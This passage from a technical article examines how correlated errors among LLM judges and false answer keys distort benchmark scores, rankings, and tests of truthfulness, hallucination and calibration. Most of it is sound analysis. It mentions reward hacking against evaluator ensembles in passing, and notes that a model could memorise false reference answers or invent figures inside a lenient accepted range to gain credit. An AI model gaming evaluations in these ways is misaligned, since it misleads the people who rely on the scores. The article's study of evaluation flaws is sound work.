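independent raters. When ρ is 1, every rater is a copy and the formula gives one, however many there are. When ρ is lower but still positive, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases are correlated at 0.9. Averaging them removes about as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random noise still averages away, to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel looks precise while remaining almost as biased as a single member.

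Copying does worse harm to methods that estimate reliability from agreement. If the second novice in the example of the specialist and two novices copies the first, the novices agree on every question, and each still agrees with the specialist on 59 per cent. With these figures, the formula from Bonald and Combes gives an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent for the novices and 59 per cent for the specialist, so the weighted vote always follows the novices.

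### Shared errors among language models

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because they are fast and much cheaper than people. Different models make many of the same errors, so their opinions are not independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on the MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did accurate models from different companies.

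Some of these "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly count as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with accurate models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

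False keys probably don't explain most of the overlap. About 2 per cent of MMLU keys are false, so they could account for roughly a sixth of the errors made by a model that scores 88 per cent. If false keys caused a sixth of the joint errors behind the 60 per cent figure, the models would still agree on 52 per cent of the rest.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across a panel of model judges. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

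The majority vote of the nine model judges was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

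On one dataset, Dawid-Skene scored 70.7 per cent, slightly below the majority vote, which is what one would expect if the method treats shared errors as a sign of reliability. On a second dataset, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points.

One can reasonably object to Kohli's standard of correctness, because the sentence pairs came from a collection made to study disagreement, and at least 80 per cent of the people who labelled them agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. On the others, a model that departs from the most common label may be reading an ambiguous sentence differently. But even on the 179 clearer pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with more definite answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

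Newer models' errors don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for weaker models left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged.

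The number of effective votes measures how much independent information a panel supplies, not how accurate it is. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which made more mistakes but different ones, and the number of effective votes rose to 3.83. Yet the panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models on their own.

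Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this trade-off for two models that each accept or reject a claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will then accept the same 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. In experiments with fifteen models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1 but had little consistent effect on shared errors.

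Large panels can also make disagreement look more useful than it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. The 98.4 per cent is weak evidence for this, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The comparison with the best single model and the finding that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average are more informative.

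*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with four models giving the same wrong answer on only 4 of 198 science problems. However, that is 2 per cent of all the problems, not of the unanimous ones. Kohli's figure, calculated the same way, is 2.9 per cent. One of the four cases may not be an error, because the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram.

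### What can be corrected without a key

Several researchers have tried to account for the correlations. Kohli used known answers to set weights for the judges that would offset their shared errors. This closed 21 per cent of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset. Gupta and Joshi found the wider evidence similarly mixed. One correlation-aware method helped in one study, but another study showed little improvement. Hossain and colleagues tested two ways of discounting redundant agreement, and neither consistently beat a majority vote.

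The average correlation among judges' votes doesn't show which judges share an error. Hossain and colleagues constructed a test in which a group of judges with the same bias swung the majority vote on more and more items. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent even as its decisions got worse.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that scores and disagreement alone cannot reveal an error common to all judges. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, for example, the votes look the same as they would if the long answers were better. Detecting such an error requires either an outside reference or a further assumption about the errors. *AGORA* (2026) describes a way of combining model judges that needs several times fewer items than Dawid-Skene, but acknowledges that it too "inherits biases that all judges share".

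Logic can sometimes serve as the further assumption. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check was enough to show that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

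### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each rater for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. Their method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if it is not the most common.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60 people in 100 say yes and expect 90 per cent of others to agree. The 40 who say no realise that the mistake is common, and expect 72 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is therefore 83 per cent for yes and 17 per cent for no. Because "no" gets 40 per cent of the votes,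 more than predicted, the method selects it.

Suppose 95 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would say yes if it were not. People who know these two figures but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict that between 60 and 95 per cent say yes. If it is the capital, 95 per cent say yes, which is more than the average prediction. If it isn't, only 60 per cent say yes, which is less than the average prediction, so more people say no than predicted. In both cases, the correct answer is more common than people predict on average.

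The proof depends on conditions that real raters may not meet. Raters must share a roughly correct idea of how others would answer in each situation. Each answer must also be more common when it is true than when it is false. If nobody has heard of Harrisburg, everyone says yes and expects everyone else to say yes, so neither answer is more common than expected. Raters must also answer honestly, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) develops a different mechanism for raters who have a stake in the result.

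The original guarantee covers questions with two possible answers and some special cases, according to *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021), though later work extended it to any number of answers. More answers make the second question harder. To rank five options, for example, a rater would have to predict how often people choose each of 120 possible orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* therefore develops a version that asks for only some of this information.

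The method is also hard to apply to existing labels, since few datasets recorded what the raters expected others to say. For language models, researchers have tried to infer these expectations from how often one model's answer accompanies another's. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that these statistics can take a lot of data to estimate and may become unreliable when the questions change or vary in hidden difficulty.

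### When disagreement is not error

All of these methods assume that one answer is right and that a rater who gives another has made a mistake. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, called this a myth of human annotation. They argued that disagreement often shows that a sentence is ambiguous or that the categories don't fit it, and that keeping only one label discards this information. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made a related case for treating differences between raters as part of the data at every stage, from collection to evaluation.

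If raters in a dataset disagree because their preferences differ, Dawid-Skene loses information and can also treat a minority preference as error. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer short summaries and 40 per cent prefer thorough ones. The model can fit this pattern by assigning the smaller group a high error rate. It will then give that group's votes less weight on every item, including those where length is not an issue.

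In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) studied software that links names in a text to Wikipedia pages. Testers normally score such software by exact match with human labels. The researchers instead showed workers the links and asked whether each was appropriate. Workers approved the software's links about as often as the dataset's own, and sometimes more often, even though the software's exact-match scores had been much lower than these approval rates.

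The result supports the complaint that exact matching is too strict, but it is weaker evidence that the software's links were right. Workers approved nearly everything, including 99.8 per cent of the dataset's own links in the largest set. Ding and colleagues mention that people tend to accept whatever option they are shown.

The objection is strongest for questions of taste and for ambiguous ones like the database column labelled "total amount", but it doesn't apply to questions of fact. Blood lactate rises during intense exercise, and if 40 raters in 100 say that it falls, those 40 are wrong. A test that accepts both answers can't show whether a model knows the physiology. Factual questions still need an answer key based on something other than the vote, such as a measurement, a calculation or a proof.

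Disagreement is still useful for deciding which items to check. In Kohli's data, the majority was right 90.9 per cent of the time when the nine judges were unanimous and 63.1 per cent when they were not. An expert with limited time should start with the split votes but also check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because disagreement can't reveal errors that all the judges share. If experts still disagree after seeing each other's evidence, the question has no reliable reference answer for now.

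## What wrong answer keys do to scores and rankings

An error in the answer key lowers the scores of models that answer correctly and raises the scores of models that give the same wrong answer as the key.

### The observed score

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's questions have false keys. On the other questions, a model is right with probability *a*. On the questions with false keys, it gives the same wrong answer as the key with probability *m*. Its expected score is

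(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

The first term is what the model earns by being right, and the second is what it earns by sharing the key's mistakes.

If a fraction *e* of a benchmark's reference answers is wrong, a model that never errs scores 1 − *e*. With *e* at 6.5 per cent, roughly the share of MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues found faulty, that model scores 93.5 per cent. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong reference answers, so a score of 95 per cent would include at least 1.5 points for wrong answers.

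When a model scores close to the ceiling, most of the points it loses come from errors in the key. If *a* is 96 per cent and *m* is 5 per cent, the model loses 9.9 points, but only 3.7 of them come from its mistakes on correctly keyed questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points.

False keys also shrink the gaps between models' scores. On true-or-false questions, a model matches a false key exactly when it is wrong. If the key's errors are random, the model's chance of matching a false key, *m*, is 1 − *a*, where *a* is its true accuracy. The expected gap between two models is then 1 − 2*e* times the true gap, where *e* is the share of keys that are false. With 6.5 per cent of keys false, a two-point lead becomes 1.74 points. Chance variation in the scores stays about the same, so a tester needs roughly a third more questions to detect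 the lead with the same confidence.

### When the weaker model scores higher

If the key's errors are not random, *m* can differ between models for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy elsewhere. In the following example, model B is weaker than model A but gives many of the same wrong answers as the key. As before, 6.5 per cent of the key's answers are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
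|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly keyed questions (*a*) | 96% | 94% |
| Rate of matching false keys (*m*) | 5% | 45% |
| Points from correctly keyed questions | 89.8 | 87.9 |
| Points from falsely keyed questions | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Observed score | 90.1% | 90.8% |

Model B scores 0.7 points higher. If its developers corrected most of these misconceptions, reducing *m* to 5 per cent, its score would drop to 88.2 per cent.

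The weaker model overtakes the stronger one only if its *m* is higher by more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the difference in *a*. At an error rate of 6.5 per cent, that factor is 14.4, so reversing a two-point lead takes a difference of about 29 points in *m*. But the 6.5 per cent figure for MMLU includes unclear questions, and only about 2 per cent of the keys are false. At 2 per cent, the factor is 49 and the required difference is 98 points. False keys alone are therefore very unlikely to reverse a two-point lead on MMLU, although they could reverse a lead of half a point.

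Differences in *m* as large as the one in the table do occur. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a reward model that agreed with labels detected as wrong 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for its peers.

### The study of ten test sets

The best-known evidence on how wrong labels affect rankings comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten widely used datasets (six image, three text and one audio). An algorithm called confident learning flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the flagged items. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample.

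Five workers judged each item independently. In most of the datasets, they saw the existing label and the algorithm's suggestion and said whether one, both or neither applied. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the algorithm's flags.

The error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent, ranging from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of doodles from an online game. In ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs, about 6 per cent of the validation images (2,916 of 50,000) had wrong labels.

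These rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged, they objected to 16 per cent of the labels, which suggests that the true rate for ImageNet is nearer 20 per cent. In more than half of those cases, both the existing label and the suggested one applied, so the key was closer to incomplete than to false.

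Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image models on ImageNet. Correcting or removing the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking on the full set, but the ranking did change on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. When the labels for these images were corrected, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

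The paper's appendix shows why the full ranking was stable. NASNet matched the wrong label on 19.6 per cent of the 1,428 images and ResNet-18 on 6.5 per cent; these are their values of *m*. But these images make up only 2.9 per cent of the test images with an agreed label, so the difference raised NASNet's overall score by about 0.4 points relative to ResNet-18's.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the systematic errors in the labels. Their results only partly fit this. The two versions of SqueezeNet, one of the smallest models, came 32nd and 33rd on the corrected labels. Two copies of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came 2nd and 28th, although they have the same design. This may be partly because ResNet-50's predictions determined which images the algorithm flagged and which new labels it suggested, which probably favoured models that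 behave like ResNet-50.

To simulate a noisier dataset, the researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images from the test set, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. They scored the models on the corrected labels throughout. ResNet-50 led ResNet-18 at the initial mislabelled share of 2.9 per cent, but the researchers report that ResNet-18 overtook it at 9 per cent. Larger models still tended to lead on the original labels, so a tester who had only those labels could have chosen the worse model.

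The 9 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 scored 82.4 per cent on the mislabelled images and ResNet-50 73.7 per cent. The two can tie at 9 per cent, by the paper's formula, only if ResNet-50 leads by less than one point on the correctly labelled images. Its usual lead on ImageNet is about six points, which would put the tie at roughly 40 per cent. A similar crossover on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, is based on only 18 mislabelled images.

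### Reordered leaderboards for language models

Later studies of language models have found larger changes in rankings, especially where the keys are worse. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI agent turns an ordinary question into a database query. They drew 100 questions at random from the BIRD benchmark, found that 48 needed correction, and ran 16 agents on the original and corrected versions.

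The agents moved by five places on average and by as many as nine. One agent, CHESS, rose from seventh to joint first as its score went from 62 to 81 per cent. Another fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards, which would be 1 if the order were the same, was 0.32.

On two of the questions, the original keys counted duplicate records that they should have ignored. SFT CodeS-15B, a weaker agent than CHESS, made the same mistake and got the points, whereas CHESS lost them. Correcting the keys reversed both results.

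When 48 per cent of the questions are faulty, such cases easily decide the ranking. The ratio (1 − *e*)/*e* is then 1.08, so a difference of 2.2 points in *m* would cancel a two-point lead.

Still, wrong answer keys may not explain all of the change in the rankings. The corrections also reworded 19 questions and changed the background information for 17, so some agents may have improved because the task was clearer. With only 16 agents, the true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

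*BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found smaller changes. Removing questions with faulty wording, such as unclear ones, moved models by up to two places in the rankings, more than using a random subset of the same size did. The answer keys for the removed questions were not necessarily wrong.

### Why rankings often survive

Rankings are easiest to trust when the errors are random. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, researchers flipped the judges' labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often judges had disagreed. The average rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.933 and 0.975. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

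Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, go further and argue that someone who only wants to know which of two models is better should often accept noisier labels. In their setup, models answer yes-or-no questions and each rater labels an item correctly with probability *q*. If the true gap between the models is ε, the expected gap on the noisy labels is (2*q* − 1)ε. This is the same shrinkage as before, with *q* in place of 1 − *e*. The better model stays ahead on average if *q* is above one half.

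Suppose a benchmark designer can afford 3,000 labels from raters who are right 80 per cent of the time. The designer could collect three labels for each of 1,000 items and take the majority vote, which is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The expected gap would then be 79 per cent of the true one. With one label for each of 3,000 items, it would be only 60 per cent.

The majority vote makes the expected gap 1.32 times as large. But labeling three times as many items once each reduces the chance variation in the gap by a factor of about 1.73 (the square root of three), so single labels are more likely to identify the better model. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies and found no exceptions.

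The single labels are much worse for measuring how good a model is. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score only 74 per cent on them. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for testers who need a precise accuracy figure. They make another for tests with expensive items, including expert exams such as Humanity's Last Exam, where writing a new question costs far more than having another person check an old one. Their proof covers only questions with two possible answers.

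Other evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy generally doesn't carry over between datasets.

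Contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions during training, can shift every model's score uniformly, or it can affect some models more than others and change their order. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) separates these effects and finds that reordering was rare among the 47 public models it examined. Wrong answer keys likewise change the order only to the extent that they affect models differently.

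### When the errors favour one model

Dorner and Hardt also work out when label errors reverse the ranking of two models. Only items that exactly one model gets right affect the gap in their scores. If the better model alone is right on 6 per cent of items and the worse model alone on 4 per cent, the true gap is two points. With labels that are 90 per cent accurate on both groups of items, the expected gap is 1.6 points. With labels that are 70 per cent accurate on the first group and 95 per cent accurate on the second, the expected gap is −1.2 points, which puts the worse model ahead.

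Dorner and Hardt assume that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right. This is plausible if people and models find the same items hard, because the better model then fails mainly on items that raters also get wrong. The assumption can fail if the worse model has trained on part of the test set and learned the errors in its labels.

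It can also fail without any leak, if a model's training labels come from the same source as the key or from people who worked in the same way. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely example from the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The researchers scored the same predictions against the original key, a 2022 correction by other researchers, and their own correction, for which three lexicographers reviewed disputed items.

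| System | Original key | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on human-labelled text, outscored the general language models on the original answer key but scored about ten points below the best of them on the latest one. Correcting the original errors also widened GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-4o-mini from 9.2 to 12.9 points.

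Philippov and colleagues found signs that the usual training data contain similar errors. They had language models relabel the data, then retrained three older specialised systems on the new labels. The systems gained several points on tests that the language models had not relabelled.

Their 2026 correction may favour language models, though. The lexicographers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disputed its label, so they could not correct errors that GPT-5.5 shared with the key. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were selected, still gained 3.3 points from the correction, which is reassuring but not conclusive because different language models share many errors. The 2022 correction is better evidence, since it predates GPT-5.5 and already puts GPT-5.5 5.7 points ahead of SANDWiCH. The reversal therefore looks secure, but the ten-point margin is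 less certain.

Rankings are also fragile when models score close to the ceiling. If two models differ by only 0.2 points in *a* and 2 per cent of the keys are false, a difference of about 10 points in *m* is enough to reverse their order. On the 2026 key, the three best language models were within 0.7 points of each other, and a paired statistical test found no significant difference between them. Correcting the key had removed much of the error, but 4,861 items were too few to rank models this close together.

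A key written by a model favours that model most. If 6 per cent of the key's answers are false and the model gives the same answers when tested, it scores 100 per cent, while a perfect model scores 94. Other models benefit to the extent that they share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on an MMLU question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, a second model that is wrong on half of the falsely keyed questions would match the key on 30 per cent of them (its *m*), which would add 1.8 points to its score.

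## What wrong answer keys do to tests of honesty

A wrong answer key can make an honesty test mark a true statement as false or score justified confidence as overconfidence. How much harm this does depends on what the test compares with the key.

### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* has 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. Its makers wrote the questions and gave each one a set of true and false reference answers, with a source. For the original results, they graded the models' answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. About 80 per cent of the answers closely matched a reference answer, so in most cases the key determined the grade.

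False keys are a particular problem in a test of misconceptions, because the people who write the test may share some of those misconceptions. Their method of choosing questions could also have raised the share of false keys. They tried some questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this one keeps a question with a false key if the model gives the true answer, because the key marks that answer wrong. The effect was probably weaker here, since GPT-3 also failed many sound questions.

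Two outside researchers checked samples of the test. The first saw 100 questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and had to pick the true one, but chose the answer the makers had labelled false on 7 per cent of them. The makers thought about half of these were real disagreements and the rest were slips, as the researcher had spent less than two minutes on each question. The second researcher answered 250 questions with internet access, and the makers marked 6 per cent of the answers false. They attributed 2 of those 6 percentage points to disagreement with their own evaluation.

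*TruthfulQA* estimates from these checks that people would disagree with 2 to 6 per cent of its evaluations, and warns that this could explain very small differences between models' scores. The estimate does not account for the 43 questions that the makers reworded afterwards. The second researcher's score of 94 per cent is also the test's human baseline. If disagreement with the key lowered that score by 2 points, the baseline should be 96.

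The warning hardly mattered in 2021, when the best model gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, but it matters more for models that score near the top of the scale. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as saturated because its questions have got into training data, and also reports incorrect reference answers. A model that has memorised the reference answers will score higher by repeating the false ones along with the true ones.

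Other keys can go out of date. In a set of 256 of the questions, 19 give no specific time frame, and the answers to about 15 of those could plausibly change over time. One of the 19 is "When did the most recent pandemic occur?" Bang and colleagues use a similar case to separate factuality from hallucination. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it is consistent with the training data. They would call it a failure of factuality, where factuality means agreement with an outside source of truth. They reserve "hallucination" for output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. A test of hallucination in this sense does not need an up-to-date key, but the tester has to know roughly what the training data contained.

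Many published scores come from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has a different weakness. Its wrong options often paraphrase one another, and since only one option can be right, a test-taker can rule out the paraphrases without knowing the subject. The makers have since released a version with two options per question. Models scored similarly on both versions, so few seem to have relied on this shortcut.

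SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, tests recall of obscure facts, such as the birth date of an Algerian painter. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the original 4,326 questions to 1,000 more reliable ones. They first removed near-duplicates, questions whose sources restricted AI companies' use of their pages, and questions from over-represented topics. They then checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicting sources.

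For this check, Haas and colleagues compared the web pages that the original raters had cited with the answers of several models that could search the web. If the answer was not a number, they corrected the key where they could and removed the question if it was ambiguous or the sources supported different answers. If the answer was a number, they removed the question when the sources did not agree with the key to within 5 per cent. The two checks removed 145 questions, or 12 per cent. The share of bad questions in the original set was probably lower, because when choosing among near-duplicates they had preferred questions that three leading models all got "wrong", and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is false.

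The score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed as follows.

| Stage | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| After removing duplicates and rebalancing | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After reconciling the sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding accepted ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The final score is only half a point above the original one, which understates the effect of the errors. Cleaning the key raised the score by 4.4 points, but Haas and colleagues then lowered it by 2.8 by removing the easiest questions to leave room for future models to improve. Some other models' scores fell significantly between the original test and the final one, including GPT-4o's by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4. The choice of hard questions may explain these drops better than the cleaning does, because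 Haas and colleagues based that choice on the failures of three models, including GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model.

The accepted ranges added 1.9 points without removing any questions, so that gain came from the marking alone. For example, the key gives the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 as 8,282. The old marking rejected the answer 8,333, and the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Ranges are sensible for figures that sources report differently, but they can be generous. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key now accepts any number between about 2.0 and 2.2 million, so a model could invent a precise figure in that range and get credit for a true statement.

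### Hallucination labels

Researchers also build detectors that flag hallucinations, in the common sense of fluent statements that are false or invented. To test a detector, they need a set of answers labeled as hallucinated or not. They usually get the labels by having a program or a model compare each answer with a short reference answer.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that such labels can follow two different criteria. Let *R* be the reference answers and *c* any claim in the model's answer. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if

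*R* does not support some claim *c*.

Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated if

*R* contradicts some claim *c*, or some specific, checkable claim *c* is false.

The two criteria give different results when an answer adds something true that the reference answer leaves out. The table applies both criteria to the question "What is the capital of France?", and its last row shows what happens if the reference answer is false.

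| Key | Model's answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | sound | sound |
| Paris | Paris, which lies on the Seine | hallucinated | sound |
| Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Paris | Lyon | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Lyon | Paris | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Factual correctness therefore solves the problem of incomplete keys but not false ones, because any answer that contradicts the reference counts as hallucinated. The human annotators in the study also started from the reference and looked elsewhere only if it did not settle a claim. If a key had wrongly said "Lyon", they would probably have passed that answer too.

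Valjakka and colleagues had three small models each answer the same 300 questions, drawn from three datasets including TruthfulQA. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The researchers report 499 sound answers and 401 hallucinated ones. They then asked seven language models to label the same answers under different instructions.

The first instruction defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support. In a run comparing the instructions, GPT-5-mini flagged 53.3 per cent of the sound answers under this definition. The second instruction added that information missing from the reference is not a hallucination unless it is false, and the same judge then flagged 11.2 per cent. It also missed more of the hallucinated answers, 60 instead of 13, but the improvement on sound answers clearly outweighed this. With the judge's approval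 as the reward, Youden's index rose from 0.43 to 0.74.

The second instruction was also longer and set out a decision procedure, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short version of the second criterion and a long version of the first. The short version still gave only 12.0 per cent false alarms, while the long version of the first criterion gave 63.5 per cent. In a separate test, false alarms under the first instruction fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent when they removed the extra details from the answers, which showed that the judge had mostly been penalising true elaborations.

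A more capable judge doesn't remove the problem. Under the first instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 76 per cent of the sound answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17 per cent. Under the second, they flagged 15 and 11 per cent. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference. GPT-5.4 may have applied the first instruction more literally, in which case many of its labels were correct under that instruction.

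Older automatic methods did worse. A classifier that checks whether the reference logically implies the answer flagged 94 per cent of the sound answers as hallucinated. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, missed about half of the hallucinated answers, even with its cut-off tuned to match the human labels. The tuned cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, but published evaluations of detectors have often used 0.3 or 0.5. Those higher cut-offs would label many more answers as hallucinated, especially long ones. A detector could then score well by flagging detailed answers, whether or not the details were true.

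The human labels in the study also contain errors. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed with the first on 29, or about 10 per cent. GPT-5-mini under the second instruction disagreed with the first annotator on 13 per cent of all 900 answers, so some of its remaining "errors" may be the annotator's. Agreement was lowest on long answers, including 258 that stopped mid-text when the models reached a length limit.

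For some tasks, the tester wants to measure whether a given text supports the answer. A summary of a report, for instance, should contain only what the report supports. Labels for this narrower question are also often wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, each with a document that did or did not support it. They found 6.7 per cent of the labels wrong and another 9.1 per cent of the examples ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the statement mentions the "Red Devils" where the news article says "United", so only a reader who knows Manchester United's nickname can connect the two.

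After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. But the correction may have favoured general language models. The annotators inspected an example only if at least one of four such models had disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label towards a language model's verdict. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but two of them were also made by OpenAI and may share o1's mistakes.

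### Confidence

Even random errors in an answer key distort tests of calibration. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, assigns 95 per cent confidence to each answer, and gets 950 right, but the key is wrong on a random 10 per cent of the questions. The model gets credit for 855 of its right answers and for 5 wrong ones that match the key's errors. The tester counts 860 correct answers instead of 950, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by nine percentage points.

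For yes-or-no questions with a share *e* of false keys, a model with true accuracy *p* has an apparent accuracy of (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*. With 10 per cent of the keys wrong, the figures are:

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

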